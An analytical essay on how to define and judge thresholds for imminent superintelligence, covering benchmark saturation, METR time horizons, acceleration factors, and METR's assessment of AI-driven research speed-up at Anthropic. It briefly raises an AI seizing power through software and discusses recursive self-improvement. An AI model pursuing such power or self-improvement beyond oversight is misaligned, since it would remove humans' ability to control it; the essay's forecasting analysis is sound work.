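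With x at 66%, seeing two events raises the probability of crunch time from 30% to only 38%, while seeing fewer than two lowers it to 6%. The list was therefore much better for refuting the claim of crunch time than for confirming it. One reader nevertheless argued that the early concession should move Barnett towards accepting the post's dates. Barnett replied that his median for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047.

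Critics also disputed that crunch time implies the events. They pointed out that an AI could seize power through software while still being unable to wash dishes. This objection would rule out a threshold that required all seven events, but it matters little when any two are enough, because the original post's author thought that the MMLU and APPS events would both happen in the world he had imagined.

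### How a fixed test ages

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026). Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Anyone who had written in July 2025 that a score of 90% on Tier 4 would mean superintelligence was close would now have to declare the threshold crossed or explain why it no longer counts.

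Barnett had described this pattern in 2022. He wrote that AI has been doing well on benchmarks since about 2012, and that whenever it masters one, researchers usually build a slightly harder one. Doubters can fairly say that earlier tests were easier than they looked, and believers that the doubters keep asking for another test. Writing the threshold down in advance settles which side must concede, but it doesn't ensure that the test is a good one.

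A model's score on a test can also depend on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games in which the player has to work out the rules and the aim without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, in the organisation's standard software. With an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next, Astra scored 99.9%. Whether it crossed a threshold of 80% would therefore depend on which setup was used. The threshold has to specify the software, and preferably the budget as well.

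People can also dispute whether a model trained on the test questions. The 2022 bet excluded results from any model that had. Researchers later changed the numbers in MATH problems and found that models did worse, which suggested that the models remembered the originals. Another reader of the bet objected that test writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so changing them makes a problem harder, and that the researchers hadn't tested people on the altered problems for comparison. If Barnett had wanted to avoid conceding, he could have argued about this for months.

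### The "weakly general AI" question

Metaculus has hosted a longer-running test of this kind. In its original form, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* counted AGI as having arrived when one unified software system could do all of the following:

- reliably pass a Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human) of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
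- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015–2020, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

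"Unified" meant the system could, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem or report on its progress in the game. The rule was meant to stop developers from combining four specialised programs.

The question is now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), and a separate question with stricter criteria covers general AI. The change was sensible, because a system could pass all four tests and still be useless for most jobs. People who quoted the original title were quoting a forecast for something much weaker than what most readers would have understood by AGI.

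Some forecasters consider the four tests too weak, because a company could train one existing model on all four tasks without making it any better at research. Others think the Turing test is too hard. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls it the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one, so a judge can look for weaknesses as the conversation goes on. A judge could, for instance, ask for something that a commercial chatbot refuses to do but a person would do readily. The SAT condition is difficult to check because companies rarely disclose how many exam papers were in their training data.

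The question may have stayed open more because of the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* than because of any limit on AI. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that AI had met the question's criteria in spirit as early as 2020, except for the game. In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* reported a similar count by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But those are three different systems, and the question requires a single system that meets all four criteria. A later model could perhaps have met them all, but somebody would have had to spend time and money teaching it to play the game.

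The forecasts suggest that people may have been predicting when anyone would bother to run the test. In July 2025 the median date on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 2 May 2027. By the end of October it had moved more than five months later, to 17 October 2027, although AI had improved in the meantime.

Metaculus also asks for the lead time between weak AGI and the first superintelligence. In late October 2025 the median was 32.8 months, and the middle half of the forecasts ranged from about 9 to 135 months. Adding 32.8 months to October 2027, the median for weak AGI, gives July 2030. But the median for the stricter general AI question was June 2033, which would put superintelligence about three years before general AI. Medians don't add exactly, and only 332 people had answered the lead time question, against about 1,800 for general AI. Still,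 anyone who used weak AGI as a threshold and took its lead time from the same page would have been combining inconsistent forecasts.

### SAR and TED-AI

Test scores seem an indirect way to find out whether AI can replace researchers, and some forecasters would rather define directly what counts as replacing them. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, editor of the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, responded to a claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition of it. She disagreed, and called for clearer milestones either way.

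The AI Futures Project had been using such milestones for some time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Lifland and colleagues define the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

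The AI Futures Project (2026) defines Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) as AI that is "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive ...". Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) requires superintelligence to be "much better" than those experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Mowshowitz uses "superintelligence" more loosely, to include both SAR and TED-AI.

SAR compares research done by AI alone with research done by people alone, but no company has to choose between the two. Suppose a laboratory produces 100 units of research a month with its staff and AI together, 30 with AI alone, and 25 with the world's best researchers and no AI. Under a literal reading of the definition, it has reached SAR, since 30 is more than 25. Yet firing the staff would reduce its output by 70%, so it keeps them, and outsiders still see it employing and recruiting people. Redundancies would also be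 poor evidence of whether a laboratory had reached SAR, because companies cut staff to save money too.

An outsider could get better evidence by asking the company to run an experiment. The company would give one set of projects to AI alone and a comparable set to strong researchers working without AI, and judges would compare the results without knowing which side produced them. The experiment would be expensive, and few researchers would volunteer to give up their tools for three months. Outsiders would also need access they rarely get, since a company would probably reach SAR with an unreleased model.

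TED-AI is easier for outsiders to test once the public can use the model. An evaluator could draw tasks at random from many professions, give them to both the AI and leading experts, and have other experts grade the work blind. The parties would have to define "virtually all" as a number, such as 95% of tasks, and decide how much sampling error to tolerate. If the AI matched the experts on 95 tasks out of 100, the true share could plausibly be between 89% and 98%.

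The TED-AI threshold may come too late. It requires AI to be free of almost every weakness that experts don't share, including weak vision, which matters little for much AI research. A company could therefore automate its research well before any of its systems met the TED-AI definition. SAR would give an earlier warning, but outsiders can hardly see it.

### Time horizons

A time horizon looks like a good compromise. An outside evaluator publishes the number, and it measures something closer to work than exam questions do. It can also, in principle, rise indefinitely, unlike a percentage score, which is capped at 100%.

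A test with no month-long tasks can't be used to check a one-month threshold. METR's software tasks go up to about 16 hours, and its later tests already gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. METR (2026) said in January that its error bars had usually been a factor of two in each direction and were getting wider as the best models solved most of the tasks.

Companies could also train their AI systems for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only about 14 samples cover tasks that take a few hours, and that a public document describes what those tasks involve. Many are cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, for which a company can buy or generate practice material. Training on this material would raise the time horizon more than it raised general ability, even though it wouldn't be cheating and companies want those skills anyway.

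An AI system's horizon depends on the kind of work the tasks come from. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether AI would succeed, although higher-priced jobs presumably take longer. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* asks why AI with a horizon of about an hour hadn't automated more of the work that takes people less than an hour, such as writing emails.

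It is also unclear where to set the threshold. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The revision is honest, but a threshold isn't much use in a bet if its author can change it by a factor of three after seeing a new model.

Forecasters disagree even more about how the horizon will grow toward the threshold. Some expect it to keep doubling at a steady rate, and others expect each doubling to come sooner than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing the setting that controls this in the AI Futures Project's model could move the predicted arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Lifland and colleagues list the same disagreement among the "huge weaknesses" of their own method.

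### Naam's case against the benchmark

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) compared the benchmark estimates with records of real work inside AI companies. He calculated that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates that convert a capabilities index into METR's horizon were 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure.

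Some of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers rather than experts in the particular field. METR had estimated that such experts might be up to ten times faster, so a task that takes an outsider ten hours might take one of OpenAI's own researchers one hour. If the whole factor of ten applies, the difference from OpenAI's figure shrinks from a factor of 33 to about 3. Naam acknowledges this, and also that the forecasters had warned that real work might lag behind.

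Transformer's *Against the METR graph* supports his complaint that the tasks are too tidy and notes that METR's own researchers listed five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones.

The best reply in METR's defense is in its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR's researchers defined 16 kinds of "messiness", such as irreversible mistakes and success that is hard to measure. They found that messiness lowers AI performance more than human performance, but that AI was improving at about the same rate on messy tasks as on neat ones. If so, benchmark horizons are too long at any given moment, but the trend is sound, and AI reaches the same horizons on real-world tasks later.

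Naam also disputes the trend. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts, so the gap is widening. This is central to the argument because a widening gap could delay the crossing for many years, longer than a fixed gap would.

OpenAI's own figures give Naam less support over a longer period. In "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours, about eight times his 80% figure for the same company.

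METR's type of curve can be used to convert that rise into a growth rate for the horizon. On this curve, the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task doubles in length. They fall from 4:1 to 1:1 when the task becomes eight times as long, which is three doublings, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.6. OpenAI's odds on the two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23:77 to 46:54, a factor of about 2.8. That corresponds to a little over two doublings of the horizon in seven months, or about one every three months. Kokotajlo estimated one every four months for METR's benchmark.

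This rough calculation combines Naam's adjusted figure with OpenAI's unadjusted one, and it doesn't rule out a slowdown after June. The tasks may also have become harder, because researchers choose what to give an agent and probably give it harder work as they come to trust it. That would hold the success rate down even as the agent improves. The success rate also depended heavily on the type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

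The table converts each source of uncertainty into time to show which ones matter most for a threshold. It assumes that the horizon doubles every four months, except in the last row.

| Source of doubt | Size | Effect on the crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| METR's usual error bars | Factor of 2 each way | 4 months each way |
| Kokotajlo's change to the horizon needed | Factor of 3 | 6 months |
| Benchmark tasks or real work at OpenAI and Google | Factor of 33 to 41 | 20 to 21 months |
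| Software or visual computer use | Factor of 40 to 100 | 21 to 27 months |
| Whether each doubling comes sooner than the last | 2028 or 2049 | 21 years |

Careful wording can remove most of the doubt in the first four rows. The parties can specify the set of tasks, the success rate and whose working time counts, and require the lower end of the error bar to exceed the threshold. Wording can't remove the doubt in the last row, but a threshold doesn't require anyone to agree beforehand on when AI will cross it.

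It is harder to say what crossing a threshold would mean. A time horizon of one month on neat software tasks would not show whether AI had sped up the company's research. METR suspects that direct estimates of how much AI speeds up work give tighter forecasts than time horizons do, and Lifland and colleagues now prefer coding speed-up to the time horizon they first used.

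## Thresholds based on how fast AI research is speeding up

If AI is good enough to help build better AI, AI research should be speeding up. Many forecasters watch the pace of research partly because they can look for a speedup without first settling which tasks AI still has to master. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that faster progress also makes a winner-take-all contest more likely, because a rival a few months behind the leader trails by a wider gap in capability. If everyone's pace doubles, a company six months behind trails by what used to be a year of progress.

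### The acceleration factor

The acceleration factor is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. A factor of 1 means the rate has not changed, and a factor of 2 means one year now brings as much progress as two years did in the earlier period.

Suppose a company's best model scores 100 on a capabilities index in March 2024, 119 in October 2025 and 142 in October 2026. The score rises by 1 point a month over the first 19 months and by about 1.92 points a month over the next 12. The acceleration factor is the second rate divided by the first, or about 1.92. Analysts usually fit a line through all the models' scores in each period, because one lucky score at an endpoint could otherwise change the factor.

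Multiplying every score on such an index by ten, or adding 500 to each, leaves the factor at 1.92, so the arbitrary units do not matter. Stretching the scale unevenly does change the factor, even though the models and their ranking stay the same. Squaring each score would raise it to 2.3, and taking the logarithm would lower it to 1.6. A threshold therefore has to specify a particular index and its scale.

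Companies also publish much larger speed-up figures that measure something else, such as the amount of code written. Anthropic reported that its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When code is easier to write, people write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, so the extra lines are less valuable. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. That calculation assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the result.

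Staff give even higher figures. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its employees felt about four times as productive with its Mythos model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would do just as well without AI if its employees did four hours' work in every hour. The author thought this very unlikely. By October, staff using the company's best internal model put the figure at about 12, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

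Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because individual gains don't produce an equal gain for a company. METR's 2025 trial with experienced programmers supports this caution, since participants believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

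Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the acceleration factor could be much smaller. Suppose half the time needed to develop a model goes on experiments and training runs that AI can't shorten, and staff get through the other half 12 times faster. The company then develops models 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.85, times as fast.

### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more capable, and ties some of them to an acceleration factor. Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes one threshold in the policy as the point at which Anthropic's AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

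The 2025 version of the policy defined the threshold more exactly, using effective training compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic would count AI research as dramatically accelerated if it observed or projected that the effective compute of the world's most capable model would grow as much in one year as it did in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic put the average at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. The shorthand "two years in one" leaves out the baseline years, the unit of progress and whose model counts. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

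In May 2026 METR, an outside group, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company hadn't adequately supported its conclusion. According to METR, the staff survey behind the conclusion was too small and its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

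Anthropic published its next risk report in August. The company stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but Benzinga (2026) reports that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests were saturating. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR later compared that version with a private one and with other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

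### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They had benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency gains, figures on code and AI spending, and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews covered a wide range of subjects but not the most sensitive ones, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data.

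The main measurement used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and everything else it had seen, METR's best guess was that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR.

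METR's team had expected a different result. In a summary reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the researchers explain that a clear acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on adding more computing power. Other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to compensate. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but would not explain why it lasted.

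METR's best guess is that about 80% of the present acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The timing is consistent with this, since the scores start to climb faster in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. One researcher told METR that Anthropic was finding promising directions because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see which worked. Claude mostly assisted researchers, but the share of Anthropic's research it did from beginning to end rose from almost none at the start of 2026 to about a quarter by August, with people supervising.

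METR's estimate of the acceleration may be too high or too low. It may be too high because the AECI favours tasks that are easy to grade, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently, and because AECI gains have sometimes understated gains in real-world impact. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where AI's test scores haven't been improving much faster than before, but AI has started to settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

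Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that AI had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised an analysis of where the company stood against its policy.

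According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since declared in the latest filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. It was still evaluating what follows from that.

### Why the same figures give different verdicts

Given the published figures, someone who bet that Anthropic would reach a factor of 2 by November 2026 is less certain to win than they might expect.

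| Basis for the ruling | Factor | Is it at least 2? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall best guess | About 2 | On the line |
| METR's plausible range | 1.3 to 3 | Either |
| AECI, counting unreleased models | 1.9 | No |
| Lower end of the AECI interval | 1.5 | No |
| Upper end of the AECI interval | 2.8 | Yes |
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private numbers | 1.97 | No |
| AECI figure published with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | No |
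| Ord's reading of the AECI scores | 1.4 | No |

Most of these figures fall short of the threshold if it is read strictly, including the 1.97, which is "less than a factor of 2". But a company deciding whether to lock up its models has no reason to treat 1.97 differently from 2, so Anthropic's declaration makes sense as a precaution. Someone who had bet that the threshold would not be met could still refuse to pay.

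When a threshold of 2 is met depends more on the standard of proof than on the second decimal place of the estimate. If the AECI interval is read as a spread of probabilities, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true factor is above 2. If the interval keeps the same proportions as the estimate rises, a rule that requires its lower end to reach 2 would not be met until the central estimate was about 2.5. A rule that requires only its upper end to reach 2 would have been met at about 1.4. Doubters will prefer the first rule, and people worried about a late warning will prefer the second.

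Ord's figure rests on his argument, as Rodriguez reports it, that Mythos came out of a much larger training run and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. In the invented example above, if 6 of the last 23 points were a jump of this kind, the other 17 points over 12 months would give a factor of 1.4. This is a good reason not to project the full slope into the future. Subtracting the jump from past progress is less fair, unless the analyst also removes any jumps from the baseline period, when companies were building larger models too. Rodriguez adds that METR redid its analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some models left out, and that almost every version still gave about 2.

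The choice of baseline can change the factor just as much. If Anthropic's normal rate in the example had been 1.2 points a month, and it had just had a slow year and a half, the factor measured against the normal rate would be 1.6. The baseline also has to stay fixed. Suppose the factor is this year's rate divided by the average rate over the previous two years. If the pace doubles and then holds, the factor rises to 2 but returns to 1 two years later, even though progress is still twice as fast as before.

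A company can also speed up because it is catching up with its rivals. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when measured against other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggested that Anthropic may have started behind its rivals or tuned its models less closely to the tests than they had. This matters for forecasting because a company that catches up with the leader makes the race closer without bringing superintelligence any nearer. The 2025 policy avoided this problem by referring to the world's most capable model.

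The choice of baseline also matters, because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration. In August Anthropic compared its pace with what it would be without AI, while METR compared it with what it used to be. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would now be 1.2 times the old one, so AI is making research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2). On the August wording, METR's best guess therefore leaves the threshold uncrossed. With the same 80% share, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one before AI was doubling it. The gap between the two measures is probably smaller than this, since AI already gave some help during the baseline years, but nobody has measured how much.

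### Google DeepMind's steady line

The same two comparisons may explain an apparent contradiction at Google DeepMind. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

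Weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" (November 2026).

Things may have changed between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely in an interview. Both statements could also be true. Research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas, so a laboratory has to do more and more work to keep its pace. If AI does the extra work, it can be a major cause of progress while the acceleration factor stays at 1. That work would count toward a threshold defined by AI's contribution, but not toward one defined by the acceleration factor.

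Whether a threshold has been met also depends on how many companies must cross it. Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace by METR's estimate, Google DeepMind reported no change in October, and OpenAI's published figures show only a small increase. A threshold of doubled pace has therefore arguably been met if one leading company is enough, but not if it applies to the leading companies as a group.

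### Models that outsiders can't use

METR's estimate relies on three systems that the public has never seen. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October respectively. Anthropic hadn't counted the newest of these when it published a factor of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Adding them raised the figure to 1.9.

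The internal models also change the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz concedes that, with only the public models, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. That is much harder to defend given that the internal models kept improving after Mythos. The August risk report contained earlier signs of this. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that on a test of how well AI can substitute for the company's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%.

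A threshold that counts only released models is easy to check, but changes in release timing can make steady progress appear to speed up or slow down. Suppose a company's internal models improve by a steady 1 point a month, and over one year the company shortens the delay between finishing a model and releasing it from six months to zero. The public sees 18 months of progress in 12 months, a factor of 1.5. If the company instead lengthens the delay from zero to six months, the public sees a factor of 0.5. A company worried about helping its rivals or alarming regulators has reasons to lengthen the delay, so public models could appear to slow down when a warning matters most.

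Counting unreleased models removes this distortion, but the company still controls the evidence. The threshold's wording would need to date each model by when its training finished and require the company to give an evaluator the scores of every model above a certain size, so that it couldn't submit only favorable scores.

### A verdict with most of the evidence removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions, to disclose that there were redactions, and to state whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. The public version omits most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and the analysis of what might slow progress down.

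McCandlish defended the decision by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a reasonable concern, but it creates a problem for anyone designing a threshold. The methods become more valuable as AI speeds up research, so the case for secrecy grows stronger as the threshold gets closer.

The unredacted evidence is mainly the AECI scores, so critics have concentrated on those. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the scores were not the main reason for METR's conclusion, only the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. A sceptic could therefore be right about the scores without refuting METR's case, and METR can't show the sceptic the rest of the evidence. Full disclosure might not end the dispute either, because METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several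 plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to put it together.

A similar gap had appeared in April, when Mythos Preview jumped ahead and Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, based on interviews with the people involved. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic admitting that this evidence was its most direct and also the hardest to substantiate publicly. METR's earlier review of the February risk report also drew on a non-public supplement from Anthropic and on passages missing from the public version.

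Outsiders can still do partial checks. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced by it. For anything that depends on the hidden evidence, the parties to a bet have only two workable options. They can leave that evidence out and rule on public scores, or they can agree beforehand to accept the evaluator's published best guess. The second option is less worrying than it sounds, because Anthropic could remove METR's evidence but could not rewrite its conclusions. However, it turns the threshold into a forecast of what METR will publish. METR's published best guess was "around twice" the old rate, so parties who had agreed to accept it would still have needed to say whether "around twice" counts as 2.

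### Curves that agree today and part tomorrow

Even if everyone agreed that the pace of progress had exactly doubled, they could still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion had begun, because the doubling could be the start of a runaway process or a single step up to a new steady pace. Ord's paper, published in August, three months before METR's, helps explain why measurement alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

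Most mathematical models of recursive self-improvement assume that the speed at which AI improves depends on how capable it already is. If A stands for capability, the usual equation is

dA/dt = kA^r

where k is a constant. When r is 1, A grows exponentially, and when r is less than 1 it grows more slowly than that. When r is greater than 1, A reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Nobody expects this to happen literally. The people who use such models think that the curve might fit for a while, until some limit takes over.

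Some recent papers derive r from an economic theory of research in which two things slow progress. First, researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, so doubling their number multiplies progress by only 2^λ, with λ no greater than 1. Second, ideas get harder to find, at a rate measured by β. If AI does the research, better AI amounts to more researchers, and r = 1 + λ − β. In this model, a singularity occurs if λ is larger than β, that is, if adding AI researchers speeds up progress by more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down.

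Ord objects that economists chose the power A^r for convenience, and that the choice determines the outcome. Under this equation, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Under dA/dt = A log A, capability also grows faster than any exponential, but it stays finite at every date.

An evaluator who perfectly measured a curve's current height, speed and acceleration still could not tell from those alone whether it will reach infinity in finite time. For example, the curves given by dA/dt = A log A (using natural logarithms) and dA/dt = A²/e match on all three when both are at A = e (about 2.72). One unit of time later, the first has risen to about 5.6 times its starting height, while the second has gone to infinity.

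Growth that explodes and growth that levels off can also start at almost the same speed. For example, the curves dA/dt = A − 0.001A² and dA/dt = A + 0.001A², both starting at A = 1, have initial speeds that differ by 0.2%. The first levels off at 1,000, while the second reaches infinity after 6.9 units of time. METR's confidence interval, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8, is far too wide to detect a difference that small.

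More data helps to some extent. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola (the shape that ends in a singularity), to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper traces to reasoning models, systems that work through a problem at length before answering. Such a test can rule out a curve that fits badly so far, but it can't distinguish between curves that fit equally well up to now and separate later. As the reasoning models illustrate, a new kind of model can also speed up progress without any feedback from AI doing research.

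Ord suggests also watching the *generation time*, the time taken by one round of the loop in which AI helps to build better AI. If each round takes three months, capability is finite after any number of rounds, no matter how large the improvement in each. A singularity requires the length of the rounds to shrink towards zero. If the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a year. Ord expects a period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers can't shorten the loop any further, which makes a singularity somewhat less likely than the economic models imply.

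Generation time could usefully supplement the acceleration factor. A company could report how long it took from putting one model to work on research to finishing the next model that the first one helped build. The completion dates of Anthropic's three unreleased models, a month or two apart, don't show generation time, because a company can train several models in parallel. A long generation time would be only slightly reassuring, because growth can be far too fast for anyone to respond to even without a singularity.

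### What forecasters made of it

Whether a speedup factor of 2 makes superintelligence imminent depends on how much progress is still needed and whether the factor keeps growing. If the factor stays at 2, the next three years will bring six years of progress at the old pace. If it starts at 2 and doubles every year, they will bring about 20. Someone who thinks superintelligence was 15 years away at the old pace should expect it within three years in the second case but not in the first.

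METR's remarks about future progress therefore probably alarmed forecasters as much as its central estimate. METR saw no sign that a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in this conclusion.

Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Even the lower end of METR's interval is above that range. He wrote that he had been seriously wrong, and that the report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely to him. Shlegeris now puts the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a SAR, probably in 2027, followed within days. In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, the speed-up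 that METR found doesn't occur until early 2027, so on this measure events are a few months ahead of the scenario.

In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures on how much research Claude does. He projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Ord's argument is a reason to be wary of projections like this, which assume a shape for the curve. This one still deserves some weight because, as Todd notes, it agrees with estimates made by other methods.

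Mowshowitz changed his view only a little and was surprised that others changed theirs so much. Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more six weeks earlier, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. He argued that anyone who needed METR to tell them about it had made a mistake beforehand. That seems slightly harsh. Anthropic had an interest in the answer, and METR had found Anthropic's earlier reasoning on the subject inadequate, so confirmation by outsiders with access to the data had some value.

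Tadepalli accepts METR's estimate but still doesn't expect superintelligence in 2027. He and Greenblatt could have agreed on the wording of an acceleration threshold, seen Anthropic cross it, and still disagreed about how much time is left.

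## Thresholds based on company, government and economic behaviour

Measurements of capability and acceleration show little about whether anyone is racing, because a laboratory with no rivals could also double the pace of its research. Observers also have to look at what companies and governments give up to stay ahead.

### What separates a race from ordinary competition

Companies also hurry to please customers, so speed alone doesn't identify a race. A better sign is that an actor accepts a loss or risk that it says it would avoid if its rivals did too. A company that would take the risk whatever its rivals did may be reckless, but it isn't acting out of fear of a rival.

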